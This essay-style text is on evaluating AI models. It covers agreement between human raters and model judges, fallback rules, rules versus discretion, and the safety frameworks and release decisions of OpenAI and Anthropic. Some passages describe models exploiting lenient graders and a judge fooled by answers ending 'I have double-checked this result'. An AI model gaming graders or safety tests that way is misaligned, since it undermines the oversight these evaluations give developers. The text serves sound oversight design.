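In most of these studies, a person agrees with a model judge about as well as with another person, which does not show that the judge is better. In the study by Min and colleagues, people agreed with a panel of three model judges on 81.0% of verdicts, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. The panel has a higher kappa only because it passed more responses than the people did, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The 81.0% rate also overstates how stable the human verdicts were, because at least one person passed 22 of the 84 responses but both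 people passed only six. A judge that failed every response would have matched the human verdicts 83.3% of the time.

A similar kappa doesn't make an automated judge interchangeable with a person. On one of their labelling tasks, whether a model kept or changed its claim, Alnasser and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between the judge and the first expert. Yet when both experts chose the same one of the four possible labels, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", raised the match rate to 85.2%.

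A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human reference is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Why agreement varies so much

Human raters can be very consistent with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. The 16 experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had an average correlation of only 0.158, but most of their scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate.

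Much of the difference seems to come from the task and its rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They and 13 language models worked from the same written instructions. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, the three authors' agreement with one another ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric. It averaged 0.61 on the seven clearer tasks and 0.28 on the rest. Excluding the oldest model, the models' agreement with people was also lower on the less clear tasks, ranging from 0.29 to 0.44, compared with 0.47 to 0.64 on the clearer ones.

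The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the clearer tasks, a model matched one author about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one of the least consistent tasks, adding clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same people labelled the same texts both times, so practice may explain some of the rise. They had skipped the training and pilot rounds that professional teams normally have, which probably made their starting agreement unusually low. Still, the result suggests that vague instructions cause much of the inconsistency that developers might blame on raters.

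A single ambiguous criterion can make raters inconsistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators checked whether 30 outputs stayed within the scope of the request. The strictest marked 13 below target and the most lenient marked one, mainly because they read the criterion differently. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), seven raters, some of them models, judged whether later research had answered a scientific question. One non-expert had a kappa of at most 0.17 with every other rater. The paper suggests that raters differed in how sceptical they were about calling a question "substantially resolved", and it advises against quoting a rate without naming the rater.

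Fallback rules tend to select the cases on which people are least consistent. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of cases where two model judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. A developer who escalates whenever its judges disagree should therefore measure human agreement on the escalated cases. In the 100-point example, if the raters' standard deviation on those cases is 15 instead of 10, it takes 15 raters rather than 7 to beat a judge with a bias of 4 points.

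### Raters who change over time

Occasion noise can be fairly small. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. That is equivalent to about 5 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

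The average absolute change ignores the direction of each change, so it can't separate occasion noise from drift. It is 1 point whether half the ratings rise by a point and half fall by a point, or all of them fall by a point, but the raters have become stricter only in the second case. A developer who has old cases rated again should calculate both the average absolute change and the average signed change.

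To detect drift, the developer can keep a fixed set of old answers, perhaps 50, and mix them unmarked into every new batch. If these answers averaged 70 in January and 63 in June, the developer needs to add about 7 points to a new model's June score before comparing it with January's scores. The raters must not recognise the old answers, so the developer needs several sets or a changing pool of raters.

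Improving the instructions also makes new results incomparable with earlier ones. Clearer instructions may make raters agree more but also change what counts as a pass. Anthropic accepted this loss of comparability when it changed both the participants and the main question between its two staff surveys, so the surveys can't show how much closer the newer model was to replacing a researcher.

### When two models get different mixtures of judges

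Falling back to human judgement on individual cases can distort a comparison even if nobody's standards change. Suppose two models are equally good. The automated judge would give each an average of 80, and people, who are stricter on every kind of answer, would give each 72. The judge is unsure about 30% of model A's answers and 10% of model B's, so those answers go to people.

$$\text{model A: } 0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 72 = 77.6$$

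$$\text{model B: } 0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 72 = 79.2$$

Model B appears to lead by 1.6 points only because the judge has lower confidence on Model A's answers, so more of them go to people, who grade more strictly. The lower confidence could come from an unfamiliar style. In general, the false gap is the difference in strictness multiplied by the difference in the share of cases sent to people, here 8 × 0.20.

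Differences in strictness of this size occur in practice. In Min and colleagues' sample, people gave responses an average score of 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the panel of model judges gave them 2.46, a gap of almost 16% of the scale. People passed 16.7% of the responses and the panel passed about 22.6%. With the same 30% and 10% shares, this difference would create a false gap of 1.2 points in pass rates, which is larger than the 0.7 points between the second-placed and third-placed models on their benchmarks. Min and colleagues avoided the problem by having the panel score every model.

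Mixing raters causes the same trouble as mixing people with machines. If one of Afrasyab's clinicians had judged model A and another model B, equally good models could have appeared to differ by up to 18 points. A similar problem arose with the study's four model judges. To reduce favouritism, Afrasyab excluded the judge from each model's own provider, which left every model with a different set of three judges. Afrasyab warns that these scores are not on a common scale. When Afrasyab instead removed the same judge for all models, the ranking stayed the same whichever judge was left out.

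The most reliable remedy is to have people score both models' answers to a prompt whenever either answer is deferred. In the example, if the two sets of deferred prompts don't overlap, people score 40% of each model's answers. Both averages then fall by 3.2 points, and the false gap disappears. This takes 80 human scores for every 100 prompts, compared with 40 under the original rule.

Blind rating is a useful addition. If raters don't know which model wrote an answer or what score the judge gave it, they can't be stricter with one model because of its name or anchor on the judge's score. Blinding doesn't correct for people being stricter than the judge in general.

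The third remedy is to have both people and the judge score some of the same answers, then use the average difference to convert one scale into the other, as in the corrected win rate. Suppose the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 12 points. With 100 answers scored by both, the developer can estimate the average difference to within about 2.4 points, and the 1.6-point correction to within about half a point. After a whole-signal switch, the developer can use the same method to link the old scores to the new ones.

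The developer should include a random sample of accepted answers among those shared answers and have people score them. The deferred answers already have both scores, but people may score them lower because the judge overrates answers it is unsure about, which is the mistake fallback is meant to correct. If people also score the accepted answers 8 points lower, the difference is probably one of strictness, and the developer should remove it. If people and the judge agree on the accepted answers and differ only on the deferred ones, model A really did give more overrated answers and deserves its lower score. Sending the same prompts to people for both models works in either case, because it removes the gap caused by strictness but keeps any gap caused by overrated answers.

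### Choices that written principles don't explain

A developer can try to limit discretion by writing down principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how well such principles account for people's choices. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two public datasets in which people had picked the better of two responses. They took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", from an earlier project on public input into AI rules. For each pair of responses, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response, if either, followed each principle better.

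The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses, which happened in 15% to 20% of pairs, and they are indifferent if none favours either response. Raters need discretion only when the principles conflict or are indifferent, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary. They measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs on which the rater picked the response the principles did not favour.

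| Who chose | Arbitrary choices, HH-RLHF | Arbitrary choices, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked which is more helpful | not collected | 20.0% |
| People, asked which is safer | not collected | 14.0% |
| Two reward models trained on the human choices | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
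| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's score is circular because GPT-4o also determined what the principles favoured. The other language models' scores may be low partly because their interpretations of the principles resemble GPT-4o's.

The 28.9% figure is best read as the share of choices that the written principles don't explain, not the share that people made at random. The raters had never seen these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. A choice counts as arbitrary if the rater preferred the clearer response for a good reason but clarity isn't on the list, or if the rater was right and GPT-4o misread a principle. The measure also compares only one recorded choice with the principles, so it can't show whether a second rater would have chosen differently. The reward models' scores suggest that much of what the principles leave unexplained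 carries over into the training signal.

Buyl and colleagues also ranked the principles by how often a rater sided with each one when it conflicted with another, using a method similar to chess ratings. The HH-RLHF raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they did not side with any principle every time. Being helpful or obedient ranked low, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

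To compare two judges, the researchers calculated the share of pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite order. On HH-RLHF, the two trained reward models differed from people on 14.3% and 20.5% of these pairs, GPT-4o and Claude on 35% to 37%, and DeepSeek on 52.8%. Switching between a general model judge and people can therefore change which values the score rewards as well as how strict it is. Subtracting a constant number of points doesn't correct for the change in values.

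The wording of the question has a similar effect. In PKU-SafeRLHF, rankings based on people's safety verdicts differed from their overall preferences on 32.1% of the pairs. If a developer changes "which is better?" to "which is safer?", the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, even if the raters are the same.

Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges in a court, who must also weigh conflicting principles. Courts publish reasons and allow appeals, and later courts can follow earlier decisions. The researchers recommend that developers likewise record discretionary choices and the reasons for them. Such a record would help a developer distinguish an annotator who weighed the principles differently from one who misread the answer.

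### When disagreement is information

This section has so far treated disagreement as a cost, but Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that developers lose knowledge when they remove it. Suppose ten people judge whether a post is hateful. Eight see nothing wrong, and two recognise a coded insult against a group they know well. A majority vote records the post as harmless and discards the only informed judgements. Averaging numerical scores reduces the minority's influence but doesn't remove it. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite earlier research on systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic or failed to recognise homophobic content as hate speech.

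They argue that the problem often begins before anyone votes, when the developer recruits too few people with relevant experience, and continues when it publishes a dataset with only the final labels. They claim only that disagreement relevant to the task is valuable. They also think recruiting by demographic category alone isn't enough, because belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the knowledge associated with it.

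The two views conflict less than they seem to, because *Noise* accepts that people may reasonably differ on matters of taste. In practice, though, a developer will find it hard to tell reasonable disagreement from unwanted inconsistency from a split vote alone.

If the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a sentence is accurate or a coding test is faulty, raters who disagree can't all be right, and averaging or voting usually helps. But Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is useful in complex objective tasks too. One engineer who notices that a test requires an undocumented function name is right even if four others missed it. The developer should collect reasons along with verdicts and let the raters see a dissenter's reason before the final vote. If the raters give their first verdicts separately, the developer also has a record of how much they initially disagreed.

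If a question depends on values, such as how blunt an answer about a user's marriage should be, disagreement among raters may be the correct result. An average score of 50 could mean that every rater found the answer mediocre, or that half loved it and half found it cruel. Training on the average ignores this difference and could produce answers that nobody much likes. In such cases it is better to report the distribution of verdicts, and which raters gave them, than to reduce the variance. The developer still has to choose an answer, but will know whose preferences it is overruling.

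Many questions mix fact and value, and two inexpensive checks can help explain why raters disagree on them. First, the developer can ask the same raters again later. If they reverse their own verdicts, the split was at least partly occasion noise, which no theory of values justifies preserving. Second, the developer can clarify the instructions. If the raters then agree, as they largely did on Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten task, the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant. Disagreement that survives both checks is the most likely to reflect a real difference in values or knowledge.

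Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when cases stay ambiguous. Suppose reviewers check 500 answers for offensiveness and find 280 acceptable, 160 offensive and 60 on which reasonable people could disagree. The share of acceptable answers is then between 56% (280/500) and 68% (340/500). If the developer requires 50%, the model passes however the 60 ambiguous answers are judged, so paying more raters to settle them would be a waste. If the developer requires 60%, the result depends on whose standard applies to those answers, which more votes can't settle.

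## Fallback rules set in advance and decisions made case by case

When reviewers can't agree on 60 of 500 answers, the developer has to choose whose standard applies. If it chooses after seeing the scores, it can pick the standard that lets its model through. Deciding whether an automated signal has failed creates the same temptation. A team has a strong reason to look for faults in a benchmark if its model has just failed it, but almost none if the model passed. A developer can guard against this by deciding beforehand what will count as a failure of the signal, but those criteria can also be wrong.

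### The case for committing in advance

The classic argument for fixed rules comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People expect the government to give in, so they build. A law against building there would have prevented the houses and made the dams unnecessary.

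The argument has three premises:

1. When the time comes to act, the best available choice differs from the one that was best to announce.
2. Other people foresee this and adjust their behaviour.
3. A binding commitment changes what they expect, and therefore what they do.

Suppose a developer plans to hold back any model that fails a safety test. Extra safety work during training ensures that the model passes, at a loss of 2 units. Holding back a finished model means a loss of 10, and releasing one that has failed means an expected loss of 6 from the harm it does. Once a model has failed, releasing it leads to the smaller loss, and the training team knows this. The team skips the extra work, the model fails, the managers release it, and the loss is 6. If the team had believed that the managers would hold the model back, it would have done the work and the loss would have been 2.

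Nobody in this example is greedy or careless, and Kydland and Prescott also assumed a policymaker who understands the consequences and wants the best outcome for everyone. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse, because the company loses money when it delays a release, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a bad one.

The firm rule also causes losses, because some tests are broken. If the test wrongly fails a sound model with probability p, the rule's average loss is 2 + 10p. With these numbers, the rule is still better than discretion as long as p is below 40%.

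The first two premises are plausible for release decisions. They are much less plausible for grading single answers, since answers don't change in response to how the developer will treat them. Training is an intermediate case. A model in training can benefit from a lenient grader without foresight, because the updates reinforce whatever the grader accepts.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a company can rewrite its own policy. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, withdrew that commitment, on the grounds that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

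Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that people who have seen one commitment withdrawn will discount the next. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

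Both points can be right. A promise doesn't change anyone's behaviour if nobody expects the developer to keep it, so a developer gains more from a modest rule it will follow than from an ambitious one it will drop under pressure.

### What happens when people override a score

Hiring provides some of the best evidence on discretionary overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured how often managers hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available, and how long their hires stayed.

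Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, a one-standard-deviation increase in overrides of the test was associated with stays about 5% shorter. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, those who overrode the test more often should have hired workers who stayed longer.

The study didn't randomly assign how often managers overrode the job test, and length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. It is harder still to apply the results to AI, because the test still predicted length of stay when managers overrode it, and the applicants hadn't been trained over thousands of steps to exploit its errors, as an AI model can be. The study therefore gives developers good reason to distrust casual overrides of a signal that recent audits support, but it provides little evidence about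 overriding a signal that has started to fail.

The managers also chose for themselves which recommendations to ignore. A fallback rule removes that choice by setting in advance which cases go to people, as the confidence threshold did in the fact-checking experiment where people improved the result.

### Broken legs

The best-known example in favour of discretion comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs.

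Meehl's book reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them, so he wasn't defending discretion in general. People too often think they have found an exception, like the one in his broken-leg example, that justifies overriding the formula.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 such predictions. It is wrong about the ten people who have broken legs and correct for about 90% of the rest. An expert who reverses only those ten predictions corrects ten errors. If she also reverses 90 others on hunches unrelated to the truth, she corrects about nine more errors but makes 81 correct predictions wrong, leaving 62 more errors than the formula alone.

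A broken leg is easy to verify, and it would change the prediction for anyone who had one. Some faults in AI tests are similar. If a coding test requires a function name that isn't in the instructions, an engineer can point to the line, and the fault affects every model. The testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off had neither property, but it may have reflected a real fault that no test covered.

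So the example supports a narrow power to set a verdict aside when there is a fact that others can check and the signal couldn't take into account. It doesn't show what a developer should do about an unexplained worry. Ignoring such worries is dangerous when new models can fail in ways nobody has listed, but acting on all of them takes a lot of resources.

Rigid rules can also fail in more ordinary ways. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its required evaluations three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's full abilities. Meeting the deadline would have produced a worse test. In response, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which shows that a sensible exception can lead to a much looser rule.

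### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar, compared the costs in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, in his sense, has its content settled before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides what was excessive. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is cheaper when similar cases come up often:

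$$\text{number of cases} > \frac{\text{extra cost of writing the rule}}{\text{saving per case}}$$

Suppose a developer needs 40 hours to write and calibrate a precise rule for sending pairs of answers to raters, and one minute per pair to apply it. Telling staff to send on "any doubtful pair" takes four hours to set up, but someone must then spend ten minutes thinking about each pair. The rule takes less total time after 240 pairs, and a developer with 10,000 pairs per comparison passes that number on the first day.

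For release decisions, by contrast, a precise rule can take years to save time overall. If it takes 400 hours to write instead of 20 and saves 30 hours of meetings per release, it recovers the extra writing time after 13 releases. At four releases a year, that takes more than three years, whereas OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months.

Kaplow's comparison therefore supports using rules to sort single cases and standards to judge whole models. The argument from commitment, however, supports rules most strongly at release, when the temptation is greatest. A developer can partly reconcile the two arguments by deciding in advance who will make the decision, by when and on what evidence, without trying to list every possible failure.

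A standard also becomes more like a rule each time a decision sets a binding precedent. But Buyl and colleagues point out that courts build up precedents slowly enough to correct them, whereas a choice about how to grade a model's answers can affect millions of conversations as soon as the developer deploys the model.

### OpenAI's division of work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Each covered model first goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses in advance to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Slower "deep dives" can follow, including attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour, laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

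A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine it. In Kaplow's terms, OpenAI uses a rule to decide when to look closely and a standard to decide what to conclude.

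The consequences are firmer. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. It also sets out an exception in advance. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the competitor.

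Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, because early tests left the company unable to rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but waiting for proof would have allowed the riskiest work to continue while uncertainty was greatest.

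The same month, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. A rule is a weak commitment if the company that wrote it plans to revise it just before it applies, although OpenAI described its new safeguards as tougher.

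The full replacement does not appear to be public yet, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes some of the new practice. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. Training without live internet access is a fixed rule in Kaplow's sense, and an outsider with access to the training process could check it without judging how dangerous a particular model is.

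### Anthropic's move away from thresholds

Anthropic began with more rule-like commitments, which tied stated safeguards to stated capability levels. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says these levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish.

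Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a poor argument for getting governments and competitors to act.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has relied mainly on Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections exist, and estimates the overall risk. The capability thresholds remain, but in the July 2026 version Anthropic says it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed them. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

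The threshold for automated AI research includes a number but still requires much judgement. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic explains that doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Measuring the speed is hard, and deciding how much of it came from automation is harder. When Anthropic saw a much steeper capability trend earlier in 2026, it attributed the change to human research.

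Later revisions changed both the thresholds and the oversight. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the weapons and automated research thresholds since the previous report. These changes make it harder to tell whether successive models are getting closer to the thresholds.

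The first results are mixed. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR, which saw a private version of the report and other confidential data, thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This supports Anthropic's claim that overall risk can be easier to judge than whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also shows a drawback of relying on overall judgement, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

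### The parts of a usable rule

A fallback rule needs a trigger that people can recognise without first deciding whether they want to fall back, such as "the judge agrees with raters on fewer than 80% of audited pairs" rather than "the judge seems unreliable". A rule can still cover vague concerns if its trigger is a written objection from a named tester.

The rule should also state its scope. A faulty coding task might justify withdrawing that task, every task by the same author, or the whole benchmark. If the developer chooses the scope afterwards, it can withdraw just enough tasks for its model to pass.

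The number and independence of the judges also matter. Several people who record their verdicts separately give more information than a meeting where the most senior person speaks first. Ideally, the judges should have nothing to gain from a launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, which gives leadership some influence over the advice it receives.

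Outside assessors can help only if they have enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. METR's agreement with Anthropic includes a useful safeguard that lets METR disclose whether the company removed anything from its review and whether its findings depended on what was removed.

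Somebody must have the authority to overrule the judges, and the rule should name that person. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the advisory group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement is better than leaving all the power with the people launching the product, as long as the board hears about the dispute in time.

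Written reasons let others check whether the judges treat similar cases alike. OpenAI says it will document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The reasons are most useful when the judges write them before learning how the decision affects the current model. A judge who declares a test broken should also have to remove it from the results of earlier models.

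The most neglected part of a fallback rule is the return condition, the stated test that an automated signal must pass before the developer relies on it again. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't give one for its automated tests. Without a return condition, a temporary fallback can become permanent because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it, or it can end as soon as the human labels become inconvenient.

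A fallback rule needs more than a date. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* describes a pause in development that has a comparable problem. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The article gives no measure of satisfactory progress, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic resumed because it had made enough progress or because it was impatient.

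### Letting people block but not approve

A developer can adopt an asymmetric rule that lets testers block a model that passed its tests but doesn't let them release one that failed. OpenAI adopted the first part of this rule when it changed its launch process after the GPT-4o episode. Its 2025 framework doesn't rule out releasing a model that failed, because the advisory group can weigh a crossed indicative threshold against other evidence.

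Suppose 20 of 200 updates have a serious fault. The tests stop 14 of the faulty updates and nine of the 180 sound ones. Testers object to half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes.

| Who can stop a release | Faulty updates stopped, of 20 | Sound updates stopped, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 14 | 9 |
| Tests or testers (asymmetric rule) | 17 | 26 |
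| Testers alone | 10 | 18 |
| Only tests and testers together | 7 | 1 |

The asymmetric rule stops three more faulty updates than tests alone, but also 17 more sound ones. The rule is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about six times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That seems likely when the model might help someone build a weapon, and less likely when the update only makes a small change in tone.

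The ban on human approval is easier to justify in this example. If testers could also override failed tests, their verdict would decide every case, as in the third row. The developer would release seven more faulty updates to avoid delaying eight sound ones. This would be worthwhile only if a faulty release were hardly worse than a delay.

The benefits are smaller if testers tend to miss the same faults as the tests. Repeated false alarms may also lead testers to stop objecting, or managers to stop listening to them.

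Under a strict version of the rule, a broken test would block every model forever. The developer can solve this by letting people reject the test but not exempt a model from it. Someone outside the product team has to show what is wrong with the test, in terms that would apply to any model, and the model then takes a corrected version. This keeps Meehl's exception for broken legs without letting people override a bad result because the model made a good impression on them.

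### A rule for the developer with 500 labels

The developer who compares each new model with the old one on 10,000 pairs could write down the following rule before testing. The numbers are illustrative, for a judge that normally agrees with raters on 85% of pairs.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Labels | Raters label 400 random pairs as an audit sample; 100 labels stay in reserve |
| Trigger: agreement | The judge agrees with raters on fewer than 320 of the 400 pairs |
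| Trigger: doubt | Any of three named testers files a written objection before seeing the scores |
| Trigger: saturation | The old and new models both score above 95% on a safety test |
| Scope | Low agreement suspends the judge's single verdicts; an objection pauses the release for up to five working days; saturation removes a pass from the case for release |
| Authority | The release manager can't cancel a trigger; a reviewer outside the product team can reject a broken test |
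| Reasons | Whoever makes a decision records the reasons the same day |
| Return condition | The judge agrees with raters on at least 332 of 400 fresh random pairs |

Suppose agreement on the next model drops to 301 of 400 pairs, or 75%. This is below the trigger of 320, so the developer stops using the judge to filter single answers or to provide rewards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because a judge that was still right on 85% of pairs would fall below 320 only about once in 350 audits.

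It can keep the corrected win rate, since the correction comes from the new model's own labels. If the judge's errors don't favour either model and the true win rate is 60%, the margin of error grows from about 3.5 points to 4.2. Abandoning the judge's verdicts completely would widen it to 4.8.

The developer uses the reserve labels to look for the cause and finds that the judge overrates answers ending in "I have double-checked this result". It changes the judge's instructions and tests the judge on 400 new pairs, which it must buy or take from the next model's audit. A judge that is back to 85% agreement meets the return condition about 88% of the time, while one still at 80% meets it only about 8% of the time. The agreement required for return is higher than the level that triggers fallback, so that a judge near 80% isn't repeatedly withdrawn and reinstated by chance.

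The audit of a later model looks normal, but one tester writes that its answers "feel evasive" and can't explain further. The developer pauses the release while the tester collects examples, most of which are medical questions. The developer then uses its 100 reserve labels to ask raters whether the old or the new model answers such questions more directly. It decides in advance that 60 or more votes for the old model will keep the release blocked. If the two models were equally direct, the old one would get that many votes only about 3% of the time.

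If the old model wins 64 comparisons, the developer has measured the fault that the tester suspected and has to fix it before release. If the old model wins 53, the pause ends and the objection stays on record. The model might still be slightly evasive, since 100 labels leave a margin of error of about ten points. If the tester can't find any pattern to test, the pause ends after five days unless a second tester has independently objected. The developer might release a faulty model under this rule, but the rule prevents a single unexplained worry from delaying a release indefinitely.

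Suppose the old model refuses 198 of 200 dangerous requests in a safety test and the new one refuses 199. The saturation trigger fires, and the new model's pass no longer counts in favour of release, although a sudden drop to 150 would still block release. People read the three failures to check whether the requests themselves are faulty. Experts from outside the product team then write harder requests.

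If the experts find a way to get dangerous instructions from the model, they can block the release. If they find nothing after two days, their approval can't replace a test under the asymmetric rule, so the developer keeps the model under stricter safeguards until it has a harder test that can distinguish models known to differ. For example, a new set of 200 requests would qualify if an older, weaker model refused 70% of them and the current one refused 85%, because the 15-point gap is well above the margin of error of about eight points.
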